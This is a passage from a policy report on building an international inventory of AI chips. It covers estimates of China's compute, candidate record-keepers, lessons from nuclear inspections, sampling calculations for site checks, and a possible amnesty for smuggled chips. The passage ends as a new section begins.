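The rented pool itself doesn't seem to have shrunk. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which ChinaTalk says would have added about as much capacity as the whole rented pool. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the pool was about 1.1 million H100e. If that is a fifth of the total, the total is about 5.6 million, twice the April figure. The world's AI computing capacity roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so growth could explain much of the change.

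Two details suggest that growth isn't the whole explanation. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. If the sites grew steadily, about 450,000 of that came after mid-April, so the rented pool in April was closer to 700,000 than to the million in the table. A total of 5.6 million would also leave about 4.5 million H100e inside China, 2.7 million more than in April. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 880,000 in all of 2026, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would add another 480,000. The new model probably counts some chips that the old one left out or rated lower.

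The share also depends on which chips the total includes. In the same model, rented chips make up a third of the capacity that China can use to train the most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters.

Other groups give different shares. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a total of 4.6 million H100e for China, about 1 million of it rented. That fits the "nearly a quarter" that the Hindustan Times attributes to the same institute. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share in overseas data centres at roughly 30%. If a rented pool of 1.1 million is 30% of the total, the total is only 3.7 million. So in late 2026, published estimates imply totals for China anywhere from 3.7 to 5.6 million H100e, even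 with the same rented pool.

### China's own figure

The Chinese government publishes a total too. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said that China had 1,882 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026)). One EFLOPS, or exaflops, is a billion billion calculations a second.

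How many H100e this is depends on the bit length. An H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so if the figure is for 16-bit numbers:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ / (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Speed roughly doubles when the bit length halves, so the same figure would mean about 0.95 million H100e if it referred to 8-bit numbers and about 3.8 million if it referred to 32-bit ones. An article on the business site EqualOcean, 沈 (2026), *Computing power is productivity*, labels the figure as 16-bit, but its byline is "AI Author", so it is weak evidence. The 16-bit reading is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China, but the three possible readings span a factor of four, so one of them was likely to be close to any reasonable estimate.

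It is also unclear which machines the figure includes. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) puts China's 2025 target at 105 EFLOPS of AI computing. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the country ended that year with 1,590 EFLOPS, about 15 times the target. Either the target was very low or the two numbers measure different things.

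The series also grows unevenly:

| Date | EFLOPS | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | Report from a computing conference |

The June figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) and the September figure from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article. If its figures are 16-bit, the table shows China adding about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025 alone. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and smuggled chips total only about a million H100e for the whole year. Different agencies published the June and December figures, so a difference in method could account for part of the jump.

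An industry count in the same unit also gives a different total. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, 87.9% more than in 2025. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official number.

Provincial figures could show how officials arrive at the total. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, about 4% of the national figure. If the other provinces published comparable numbers, researchers could check whether the provincial totals add up to 1,590 EFLOPS.

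For an inspector, the most useful figure in the Bulgarian article is probably that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which makes at least 520,000 chips in total. Unlike EFLOPS, chips and buildings can be entered directly in an inventory.

### The error in a baseline made now

ChinaTalk's April interval ran from about 36% below its central estimate to 70% above it. Nothing published since then justifies a narrower interval. Applying the same proportions to the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million H100e gives a range of about 3 to 8 million.

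An error of this size can make it impossible to tell whether a country is breaking a rule. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, to cap China's total AI computing capacity at 10% of America's. Epoch AI's shares imply that the United States had about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the cap would have been about 1.4 million. The estimate for chips in China ranged from 1.1 to 3.0 million, so nobody could have been certain whether China was over the cap. If the cap had included rented chips, even the low estimate would have exceeded it.

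Rented capacity adds about 1.2 million H100e to the width of the April interval, more than any other source. Smuggling adds 1.15 million, Chinese production 0.54 million and legal imports 0.18 million. Exact figures for either rentals or smuggling would narrow the range by almost 40%, but only rentals have a paper record that outsiders could realistically obtain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers reserve computing in Southeast Asia through contracts of five to seven years. There would also be few contracts, since ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

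The data-centre operators' customer contracts would therefore improve an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies can use more than any other single record. They would not improve a count of the chips inside China, because more than 60% of the uncertainty in that count comes from smuggling. The best record for that count would be the serial numbers of the chips in Chinese data centres, starting with the 52 largest, but outsiders can't get those without the Chinese government's consent.

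## Who could compile the inventory

No organisation holds all the records described so far, so whoever compiles the inventory needs the legal power to get them from others and must produce a result that rival governments will take seriously. The table compares the candidates, and its last column gives a rough judgement of how much new work each would have to do.

| Compiler | What it sees best | What it might hide | Legal power | Extra cost |
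|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | First deliveries, by model and buyer | Customers that diverted chips | Only what their contracts allow | Low |
| Foundries and memory makers | Processors and memory, by customer | Customers' production plans | Only what their contracts allow | Low |
| US Commerce Department | Licensed exports | Signs that its controls are failing | Strong, and reaches abroad | Moderate |
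| Customs services | Goods crossing a border | Trade the country profits from | Strong at the border | Low |
| Governments hosting data centres | Sites, power use and operators | Military sites and valuable tenants | Strong at home | Moderate |
| Independent researchers | Public records and satellite images | Very little | None | Low |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret sites and private messages | Sources and methods | None that other states accept | High |
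| International body | What its members hand over | What its members won't let it publish | Whatever a treaty grants | High |

### Chip makers

Vendors could list the first buyers more easily than anyone else, because they would only have to copy their own delivery records. Foundries and memory makers could do the same for the parts they supplied. But these companies don't see resales, and they can't make a customer explain where its chips went unless a contract requires it.

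Vendors also have a conflict of interest. Suppose a customer bought 20,000 chips and can show only 12,000. A vendor that reports the gap may lose the account and give prosecutors evidence about its own sales. US export rules punish sellers who know that a buyer will divert the goods, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge. Checking is still risky for a vendor, because it can't easily keep selling after it finds a gap. It was journalists who published the comparison between Megaspeed's imports and the servers Nvidia had catalogued.

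Vendors could probably find out more than they do now about who uses their chips. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. If Nvidia can set such a limit, it can also ask its partners who their customers are.

A government could reduce the conflict by making the vendor, its foundry and its server builders report separately, so it could compare their reports. TSMC rarely deals with the final buyers, so it has less reason to protect them. But it must protect the secrets of competing chip designers, so it would probably give its files to a government more willingly than to a public register.

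### The US Commerce Department

The Commerce Department has more power outside its own territory than any other candidate. It can demand records from American vendors and from many foreign companies that use American technology. Its November 2026 rule makes foreign foundries check who owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), and officials may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

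The Commerce Department is less well placed to count chips at home, because export licences don't cover chips sold for use in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have helped a little by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule for regular reports. A full domestic count would need a similar reporting requirement with a much lower threshold.

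The department also can't freely share what it has. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires it to keep licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask for the files, but a committee may publish confidential ones only if its full membership decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. This is probably how the House Foreign Affairs Committee released its licence records in November 2026. An inventory couldn't rely on such releases for regular updates, because each one depends on a committee's vote.

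Publishing totals instead of names only partly solves this. If two companies in a country had licences, each could work out the other's purchases by subtracting its own from the total. It would be simpler to ask the companies, since the law restricts officials and not the firms that applied for licences. Nvidia could contribute its licence files to an inventory, as far as its contracts with customers allow. An international agreement that needed regular access to this information would be safer with its own legislation.

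Other governments would also have reason to doubt the department's numbers, because it has a policy to defend. Its estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was far below Epoch AI's, and a low figure makes export controls look successful. A Chinese official would suspect that someone had lowered the number on purpose, though this doesn't show that anyone did.

### Customs services

Taiwan's customs service probably handles more AI hardware exports than any other, and it records who the exporter is. In a transit country such as Malaysia or Singapore, customs officers see both arrivals and departures, so they could compile a material balance for the whole country. This would cost little because traders already file the declarations. But customs officers lose track of a server once it clears the border, and transit countries have a reason not to inspect shipments too closely because they benefit from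 the trade through their ports and free trade zones.

Taiwan's records raise a diplomatic problem too, because China doesn't recognise Taiwan's government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

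### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Unlike most other candidates, host governments can send officials into buildings. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) adds that companies applying to build data centres would also have to name the operator and location. The Vanguard USA reported that only 55 of the 117 approved projects were running, so officials could probably visit every working site within months.

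Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Power data could help to catch this, since a site that had imported 10,000 chips but used almost no electricity would stand out. Power data are much less useful for counting chips. If half of a site's 20 megawatts goes to its chips, it could be running 10,000 chips at 1,000 watts each or about 14,300 H100s at 700 watts each, and it could hold more if many were idle. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes the same objection and adds that the plan lacks physical audits.

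Another gap is that the plan covers only imports, so Malaysia would also need a one-time declaration of the chips already installed. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that data centres would have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls. That would leave out weaker GPUs and perhaps some Chinese chips. The minister hasn't said whether operators must give chip models or serial numbers.

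The ministry also doesn't know which customers are based in China. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only the building and power and may not know who uses the machines. The government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, so it won't produce a count for the end of 2026.

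Malaysia also has a lot to lose from strict checks. Data centres made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion and reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny could slow the industry. A host government may therefore prefer self-reporting by operators to inspections that might uncover problems.

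Similar rules elsewhere mostly concern energy. Under a 2024 European Union regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and installed power to a European database. A site with fewer than 500 modern AI chips would reach that threshold, which is far below Biden's, but operators don't have to report how many chips they have. The EU could start an inventory with little extra effort by adding a question about chip models and numbers to the form.

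### Researchers and intelligence agencies

Independent researchers have already produced the best public count, and they have little reason to hide anything. They publish their assumptions, so a Chinese analyst who distrusts an American institute can change the assumptions and recalculate. But researchers can't demand records, and they often rely on one another's estimates.

Intelligence agencies can look for chips that don't appear in any records. They find large sites most easily. For international checks on clusters of about 1,000 H100e, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as more useful than satellite images. Agencies also can't show their evidence without exposing their sources. In 2003, American officials presented intelligence about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and other governments would remember that if Washington announced a chip total for China without explaining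 it.

Intelligence agencies are probably more useful for providing tips than for compiling a count. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea after member states gave it intelligence. If an inspector follows up a tip and finds a building full of chips, everyone can examine that evidence.

### International registers

The literature offers several designs for an international compiler, and they would get data from distrustful states in different ways.

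A non-profit register would operate mostly without governments. Manufacturers would report new chips, and buyers and sellers would confirm each transfer. To give owners a reason to report, manufacturers could charge a deposit that the register would repay over several years to owners with accurate entries. With a $1,500 deposit on each $30,000 chip, an owner of 1,000 chips would have $1.5 million at stake. A university or small cloud company would want that money back, but a smuggler could accept the loss as a business expense. A government could also forbid its companies to take part, so the register would be weakest in the countries that other countries worry about most.

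*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would put its registry of chip production and sales under a central verification body. Governments would still control exports, using the registry's data to refuse licences to companies with suspicious reports, and could also cut off those companies' access to design software and chipmaking machines. This would work well on companies that depend on those supplies, but Huawei already works under such controls, so threatening it with more would achieve little. The proposal also suggests that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help define which chips to count, and China would probably see a body that grew out of this group as an extension of export controls.

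Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which assumes mutual distrust, states would send their chip registers to a Coalition Technical Body. Its head would answer to a council made up at first of the United States and China. The body would have to pass everything it received to both countries unfiltered, and each would check the data against its own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the body's staff.

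This design has two weaknesses. Inspecting a suspected site at short notice would require consensus in the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country might take the refusal as a sign of guilt, but it wouldn't get the chip count. Other members would also have to accept that Washington and Beijing would receive lists of their data centres. The United States and China could offer them access to chips in return, or an inventory could give the two powers only national totals for countries that posed little risk.

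The United Nations' scientific advisers list the total number of AI chips in use among the things a verification system could track. In their brief, they favour building checks into the hardware when states can't find a third party they all trust, but such checks wouldn't help count existing chips.

### Whether rivals would believe each other's counts

A government's count of its own chips will rarely convince a rival. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A declaration is more believable if it includes chips the rival hadn't found, because a cheating state could have left them out. It is also more believable if it matches records the declaring state doesn't control, such as those of Samsung's memory shipments.

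Rival counts can be compared, but only if both sides break them down. Suppose country A estimates country B's chips and B then makes its own declaration:

| Chips in B | A's estimate | B's declaration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models that B could buy legally | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | −20,000 |
| Foreign models banned for sale to B | 200,000 | 60,000 | −140,000 |
| B's own models | 800,000 | 960,000 | +160,000 |
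| Total | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |

The totals match exactly even though the parts differ. Failed chips could easily explain the first difference. The second could mean that B is hiding 140,000 smuggled chips or that A's smuggling estimate was too high. The third suggests that A underestimated how many chips B's factories made, or that B listed chips it doesn't have. Smuggling estimates are too uncertain for A to fairly accuse B on this evidence. Inspectors would have to visit B's data centres, starting with those that declared few banned chips but had the space and power for many.

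The SALT II nuclear treaty of 1979 is a precedent for agreeing on numbers first. It came with a memorandum in which the United States and the Soviet Union stated how many strategic weapons of each type they had. But satellites had already given each side a good idea of the other's missile silos, and AI chips are much easier to hide.

### A workable sequence

Each government could start with a national count, which needs nobody else's consent. The United States could get delivery files from the chip designers and data on holdings from the five companies that own most of the world's capacity, then move on to the smaller owners. China could start with its 52 largest AI computing centres. Host countries such as Malaysia could use a better version of the disclosure form.

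The second step is a confidential exchange. Scher and colleagues describe annual disclosures between the United States and China that would include the locations and capacities of data centres. To make the counts comparable, both governments would need to use the same date and list of chip models. They should also hand over their counts at the same time, so that neither could adjust its figures to fit what the other already knew.

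Joint checking would come last and begin with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues would put clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. They expect the early steps to cover most chips because a few large clusters hold most of the capacity. Inspectors from both countries could also jointly check samples of vendors' sales files, which would expose fewer trade secrets than handing over the complete files.

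The main objection is that the first step is easiest in the United States, where a careful count would improve the figures for chips that are already fairly well documented. China could stop after its own count and share nothing. Both counts would also go out of date within a year or two unless the two governments kept updating them.

If the Commerce Department ran the American count and also used it to prosecute smugglers, small cloud companies would have good reason to report as little as possible. A separate statistical agency that couldn't pass individual answers to prosecutors would probably get more honest replies, but it would have to withhold information about some of the diverted chips it found.

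## Whether owners would declare truthfully, and how to check

Like companies that fear prosecution, states have a reason to misreport their chips. A state might want a secret reserve in case its rival cheats or the agreement collapses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that such a reserve would be small, because inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e would take only 12 days to reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

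Some owners would under-declare to protect secrets. Baker and colleagues think this reason is weaker than it seems, because a list of a company's chips is less useful to a rival than a record of its computations, which could include its models and algorithms.

Other owners would declare more chips than they have. If an agreement limited each country to 80% of the chips it declares, a country with 10,000 chips could keep 8,000 by declaring honestly. If it declared 12,500, it could keep all 10,000. It could also list broken A100s as working to raise its limit, and hide an equal number of Blackwells so that its total would look right. Basing the limit on an independent count would remove most of the benefit of lying.

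A state might also exaggerate its chip count to look stronger to rivals, and officials might do so to meet a growth target. A leasing company might list chips it has pledged to a lender but no longer owns.

Owners' best reason to be honest is probably continued access to new chips. Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100e and expects its capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world's. It would have about 156,000 in three years. If it hid 1,000, it would risk being cut off by its suppliers and losing the roughly 146,000 it expected to add. This reason doesn't apply to Huawei, which US controls have already cut off from most foreign suppliers. It would also disappear if production were frozen, because nobody could buy new chips.

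### South Africa's first declaration

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and the uranium core of a seventh, then dismantled them. By 6 September 1991 it had melted down the weapons uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. On 16 September it signed an inspection agreement, and in October it submitted its first list of nuclear material.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how inspectors tested whether the list was complete. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons. The inspectors asked for more and received the accounts of a second enrichment plant, records of uranium imports and movements, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many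 went back to the mid-1970s.

The inspectors then calculated a material balance for each plant and found apparent discrepancies, which may have come from poor measurement. The pilot plant's managers hadn't measured its depleted uranium carefully because they thought it had little value. South Africa did withhold the shipping documents for some imports, to keep its suppliers' names secret.

In March 1993 the South African president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. By that September, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors had made 22 trips there, carried out more than 150 inspections and examined many thousands of records. The pilot plant's discrepancy had shrunk substantially, and the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

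The first list therefore seems to have been right about the highly enriched uranium, although it didn't mention the weapons. South Africa didn't have to reveal its past weapons programme when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, the figures matched only after inspectors added weapons uranium that South Africa hadn't reported. But the IAEA found that this uranium was already under inspection when the agreement took effect. The IAEA's report is probably the better evidence, since it describes the inspectors' own audit.

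Visiting a site didn't always reveal its history. In 1992 the inspectors followed a tip to Vastrap, a military target range in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a building that the air force used for storage and found no evidence of nuclear tests. A year later they learned that the weapons programme had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s, although it never carried out a test.

Full assurance took much longer. The Belfer Center notes that the agency's statement for 2010, 19 years after the first list, was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

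### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea submitted its first list on 4 May 1992, saying it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But laboratory analysis of the plutonium and the waste indicated several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

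In a briefing to the UN Security Council, IAEA head Hans Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that didn't match (IAEA, 1993). Each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Satellite photographs from another government showed two possible waste sites. Inspectors had already visited a building at one of them and seen a single storey, but the photographs showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

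On 9 February 1993 the inspectors formally asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. It also objected to the use of another country's information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. After eleven months of work, the inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong but could not tell how large the error was.

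### Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union

Baker finds that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting the country. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes. Its first nuclear declaration left out its secret uranium enrichment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment in July 1991, after inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. It handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

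Iraq also destroyed some banned weapons in secret in 1991 and kept poor records of it, so it later struggled to prove that they were gone. An owner who scraps chips without paperwork would have the same problem.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international inspectors confirmed the destruction of that stock. They later found traces of agents that Syria hadn't listed, and Syria amended its declaration many times. A UN-backed investigation also found the government responsible for a 2017 attack with the nerve agent sarin. Destroying everything on the list therefore didn't show that the list was complete.

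The data exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union went better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each country listed how many missiles of the banned types it had and where they were. They then destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Baker describes how each country checked the other's lists with satellites and fairly simple on-site measurements.

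Even so, the Soviet list left out missiles of a banned type that the Soviet Union had given to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty. The United States learned of them in 1990. A chip inventory would have a similar gap if a country could lend chips to an ally that hadn't joined the agreement.

### Why some declarations held up

According to Baker, the strongest inspection systems in each kind of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because some violations may have gone undiscovered and few states seem to have attempted serious ones under those systems.

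The IAEA attributes the South African result to sustained effort by inspectors and to the country's cooperation and transparency. South Africa had already given up its weapons, so it had little to lose by cooperating. Inspectors can't create that willingness in a state that wants to keep a secret reserve, but they can ask it for the same things, including old records and access to places it didn't list.

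In North Korea, Iraq and Syria, inspectors learned important facts from sources the government hadn't offered, such as laboratory samples, satellite photographs and a defector. Inspectors looking for chips would have less to work with, because a chip on a shelf leaves no waste and gives off no heat. They would have to look for mismatches in paperwork instead. If a country declared 100,000 chips that each need five stacks of memory, but memory makers' records showed that it had received 700,000 stacks, the country would have to explain the other 200,000.

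### Testing the declared sites

Inspectors don't have to visit every declared site to test whether a declaration is correct. Suppose a country declares thousands of sites, and 5% of the entries are false. An inspector who picks a site at random has a 95% chance of picking an honest one. The chance that n random inspections all miss the false entries is:

0.95ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, this has to be at most 0.05:

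n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So the inspectors need 59 visits. The number depends mainly on the share of false entries:

| Share of sites with false entries | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

When a small share of sites are falsely declared, the number of inspections needed is about 3 divided by that share. The total number of sites hardly matters unless the country has only a few. If it had 100 sites and five were falsely declared, 45 inspections would be enough, because each visit would leave fewer unexamined sites.

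These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false entry. But an owner might install dummy servers, as in some smuggling cases. If a visit had only an 80% chance of exposing a false entry, inspectors would need 74 visits instead of 59.

If 59 inspections found no false entries, inspectors could reasonably conclude that fewer than 5% were false, but not that all were true. Even if 2% were false, there would be about a 30% chance of finding none. Inspectors should also weight their selection towards large sites, because a false entry for 10,000 chips matters far more than one for 20.

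The visits also have to come at short notice or close together, to prevent shuffling between sites, as in the Northmoor example. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa checked stocks at several facilities almost simultaneously in August 1992.

### Why sampling misses hidden sites

The country in the earlier example truthfully declared 7,000 chips and kept another 3,000 in a secret building. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the declared sites, or all of them, and find nothing wrong, because the secret building isn't on the country's list.

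The result is different if inspectors choose from a list the country didn't write. Suppose the vendors' delivery records contain the serial numbers of all 10,000 chips. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 30% chance of being one of the hidden ones, so the chance that nine choices all miss them is:

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

Checking nine serial numbers would therefore give a 96% chance of picking at least one chip that the country couldn't show without revealing its secret. The country could claim that the chip had failed, so inspectors would probably want to check more than nine. The method also wouldn't find a chip that the country had made itself or smuggled in under another buyer's name, because it relies on the vendors' records.

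Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. They expect this to be difficult for chips already in use, though inspectors could perhaps trace many of them afterwards.

### Checks for undeclared chips

A country that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is therefore only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching false entries at declared sites but a 30% chance of finding a secret site, the country would build a secret site and face roughly a 30% risk of being caught, and more visits to declared sites wouldn't raise that risk.

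**Supplier and financial records.** Checks on owners' declarations would naturally start with vendor and customs records, despite the gaps described earlier. Scher and colleagues think these records would help even with secret government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment. If a country bought enough specialised cooling equipment for 20 data centres and declared 15, inspectors would have a reason to ask about the other five. Auditors could also check whether a company's spending fits the number of chips it declared. A company could forge its accounts, but it would have to trust more employees to keep quiet.

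Interviews with people who build and run data centres may reveal a hidden site, for example if two technicians give different accounts of where a shipment went. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a narrow range of questions in advance, so the interviews don't expose trade secrets. Employees could agree on a false story, but they might struggle to tell it consistently.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can't report a missing building if they don't know their employer left it out. Baker and colleagues would therefore let staff see some of their employer's declarations confidentially. They would also hold regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence staff. Employees would have anonymous reporting channels and perhaps rewards for reporting.

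Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. A few trusted people could guard a warehouse of unused chips, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret training project than a secret stockpile. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a state could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these measures are, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

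Governments can use spies, intercepted messages and satellites to check a declaration without the other country's consent. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. North Korea objected when inspectors used another country's information, so an agreement should state in advance that inspectors may use such information to choose where to look.

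**Inspections of buildings.** Satellite images or tips can lead inspectors to a suspected site, though Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded data centre underwater or otherwise out of sight. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking plans and visiting data centres during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Such checks could have exposed the concealed floor in North Korea, but they wouldn't help with buildings finished before an agreement began, unless inspectors measured those buildings.

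Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, each of which could be small enough to escape notice.

Inspectors may never find a small reserve of undeclared chips, but other rules can limit its value. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that cheats would still want to use the large monitored clusters, because most of the computing capacity is there. If developers had to submit their training code for review, inspectors could keep methods discovered at a secret site off those clusters.

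Most of these checks will produce suspicion rather than proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and finally demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some clusters. Some mismatches are honest mistakes. Blix told the Security Council that errors in first declarations are common and that inspectors normally clear them up.

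### Amnesty for smuggled chips

An amnesty would let owners declare smuggled chips without punishment. The case for it depends on how owners weigh the risk of getting caught. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 smuggled chips worth $30 million. Without an amnesty, if it declares them, it loses the chips and pays a $30 million fine, for a total loss of $60 million. If it hides them and inspectors find them, it loses the chips and pays a $90 million fine, for a total loss of $120 million. A company that cared only about money would hide the chips unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 60/120, or 50%.

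| Treatment of declared chips | Cost of declaring | Chance of discovery above which declaring is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes the chips and fines the owner | $60 million | 50% |
| The government buys the chips at half price | $15 million | 12.5% |
| The owner keeps the chips and pays $3 million for monitoring | $3 million | 2.5% |

Inspectors could promise nowhere near a 50% chance of discovery for a small owner, but 12.5% might be believable. Serial numbers in the declarations would also show which original buyers had lost chips and prevent the inventory from counting those chips twice. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright and put them in monitored data centres, which would fit the middle row. At $30,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would cost about $14 billion, or $7 billion at half price.

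The case against amnesty is that it rewards companies that broke the rules over those that obeyed them. It could also encourage more smuggling, because a chip that its owner can later legalise is worth more on the black market. If buyers expected a second amnesty, they would have less reason to stop buying smuggled chips.

A cut-off date in the past would help, since vendors' records would show when each chip was first sold and inspectors could refuse any first sold after that date. But it wouldn't exclude a chip bought legally before the date and smuggled afterwards. Governments could also protect only the final owners and keep prosecuting brokers, but some owners would then stay silent to protect their suppliers.

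The effect of an amnesty also depends on which government grants it. Owning these chips is legal in China, so a Chinese company mostly has to fear American sanctions and the loss of its suppliers. Only the US government could lift that threat, and it would have to forgive companies that evaded its export controls. It would probably want something in return, such as serial numbers or site inspections.

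An amnesty would be most useful for private owners who bought through dealers and have no strategic reason to hide their chips. It would do little to uncover a government's secret reserve. Governments could offer it once, for chips sold before a past date, on condition that the chips go into monitored data centres. A period for correcting honest mistakes in the first declaration would also help, because owners who expect to be punished for any correction have a reason to stick to a wrong number.

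## Keeping sale and ownership records for later use

Most of these checks need old records. Governments that don't want to pay for a full count now could make companies keep those records, and compile the inventory only if they reach an agreement. Storage would cost very little. At 100 kilobytes per chip, files on all 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The larger costs would come later, when someone had to find the files, compare them and visit the sites.

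### What to keep

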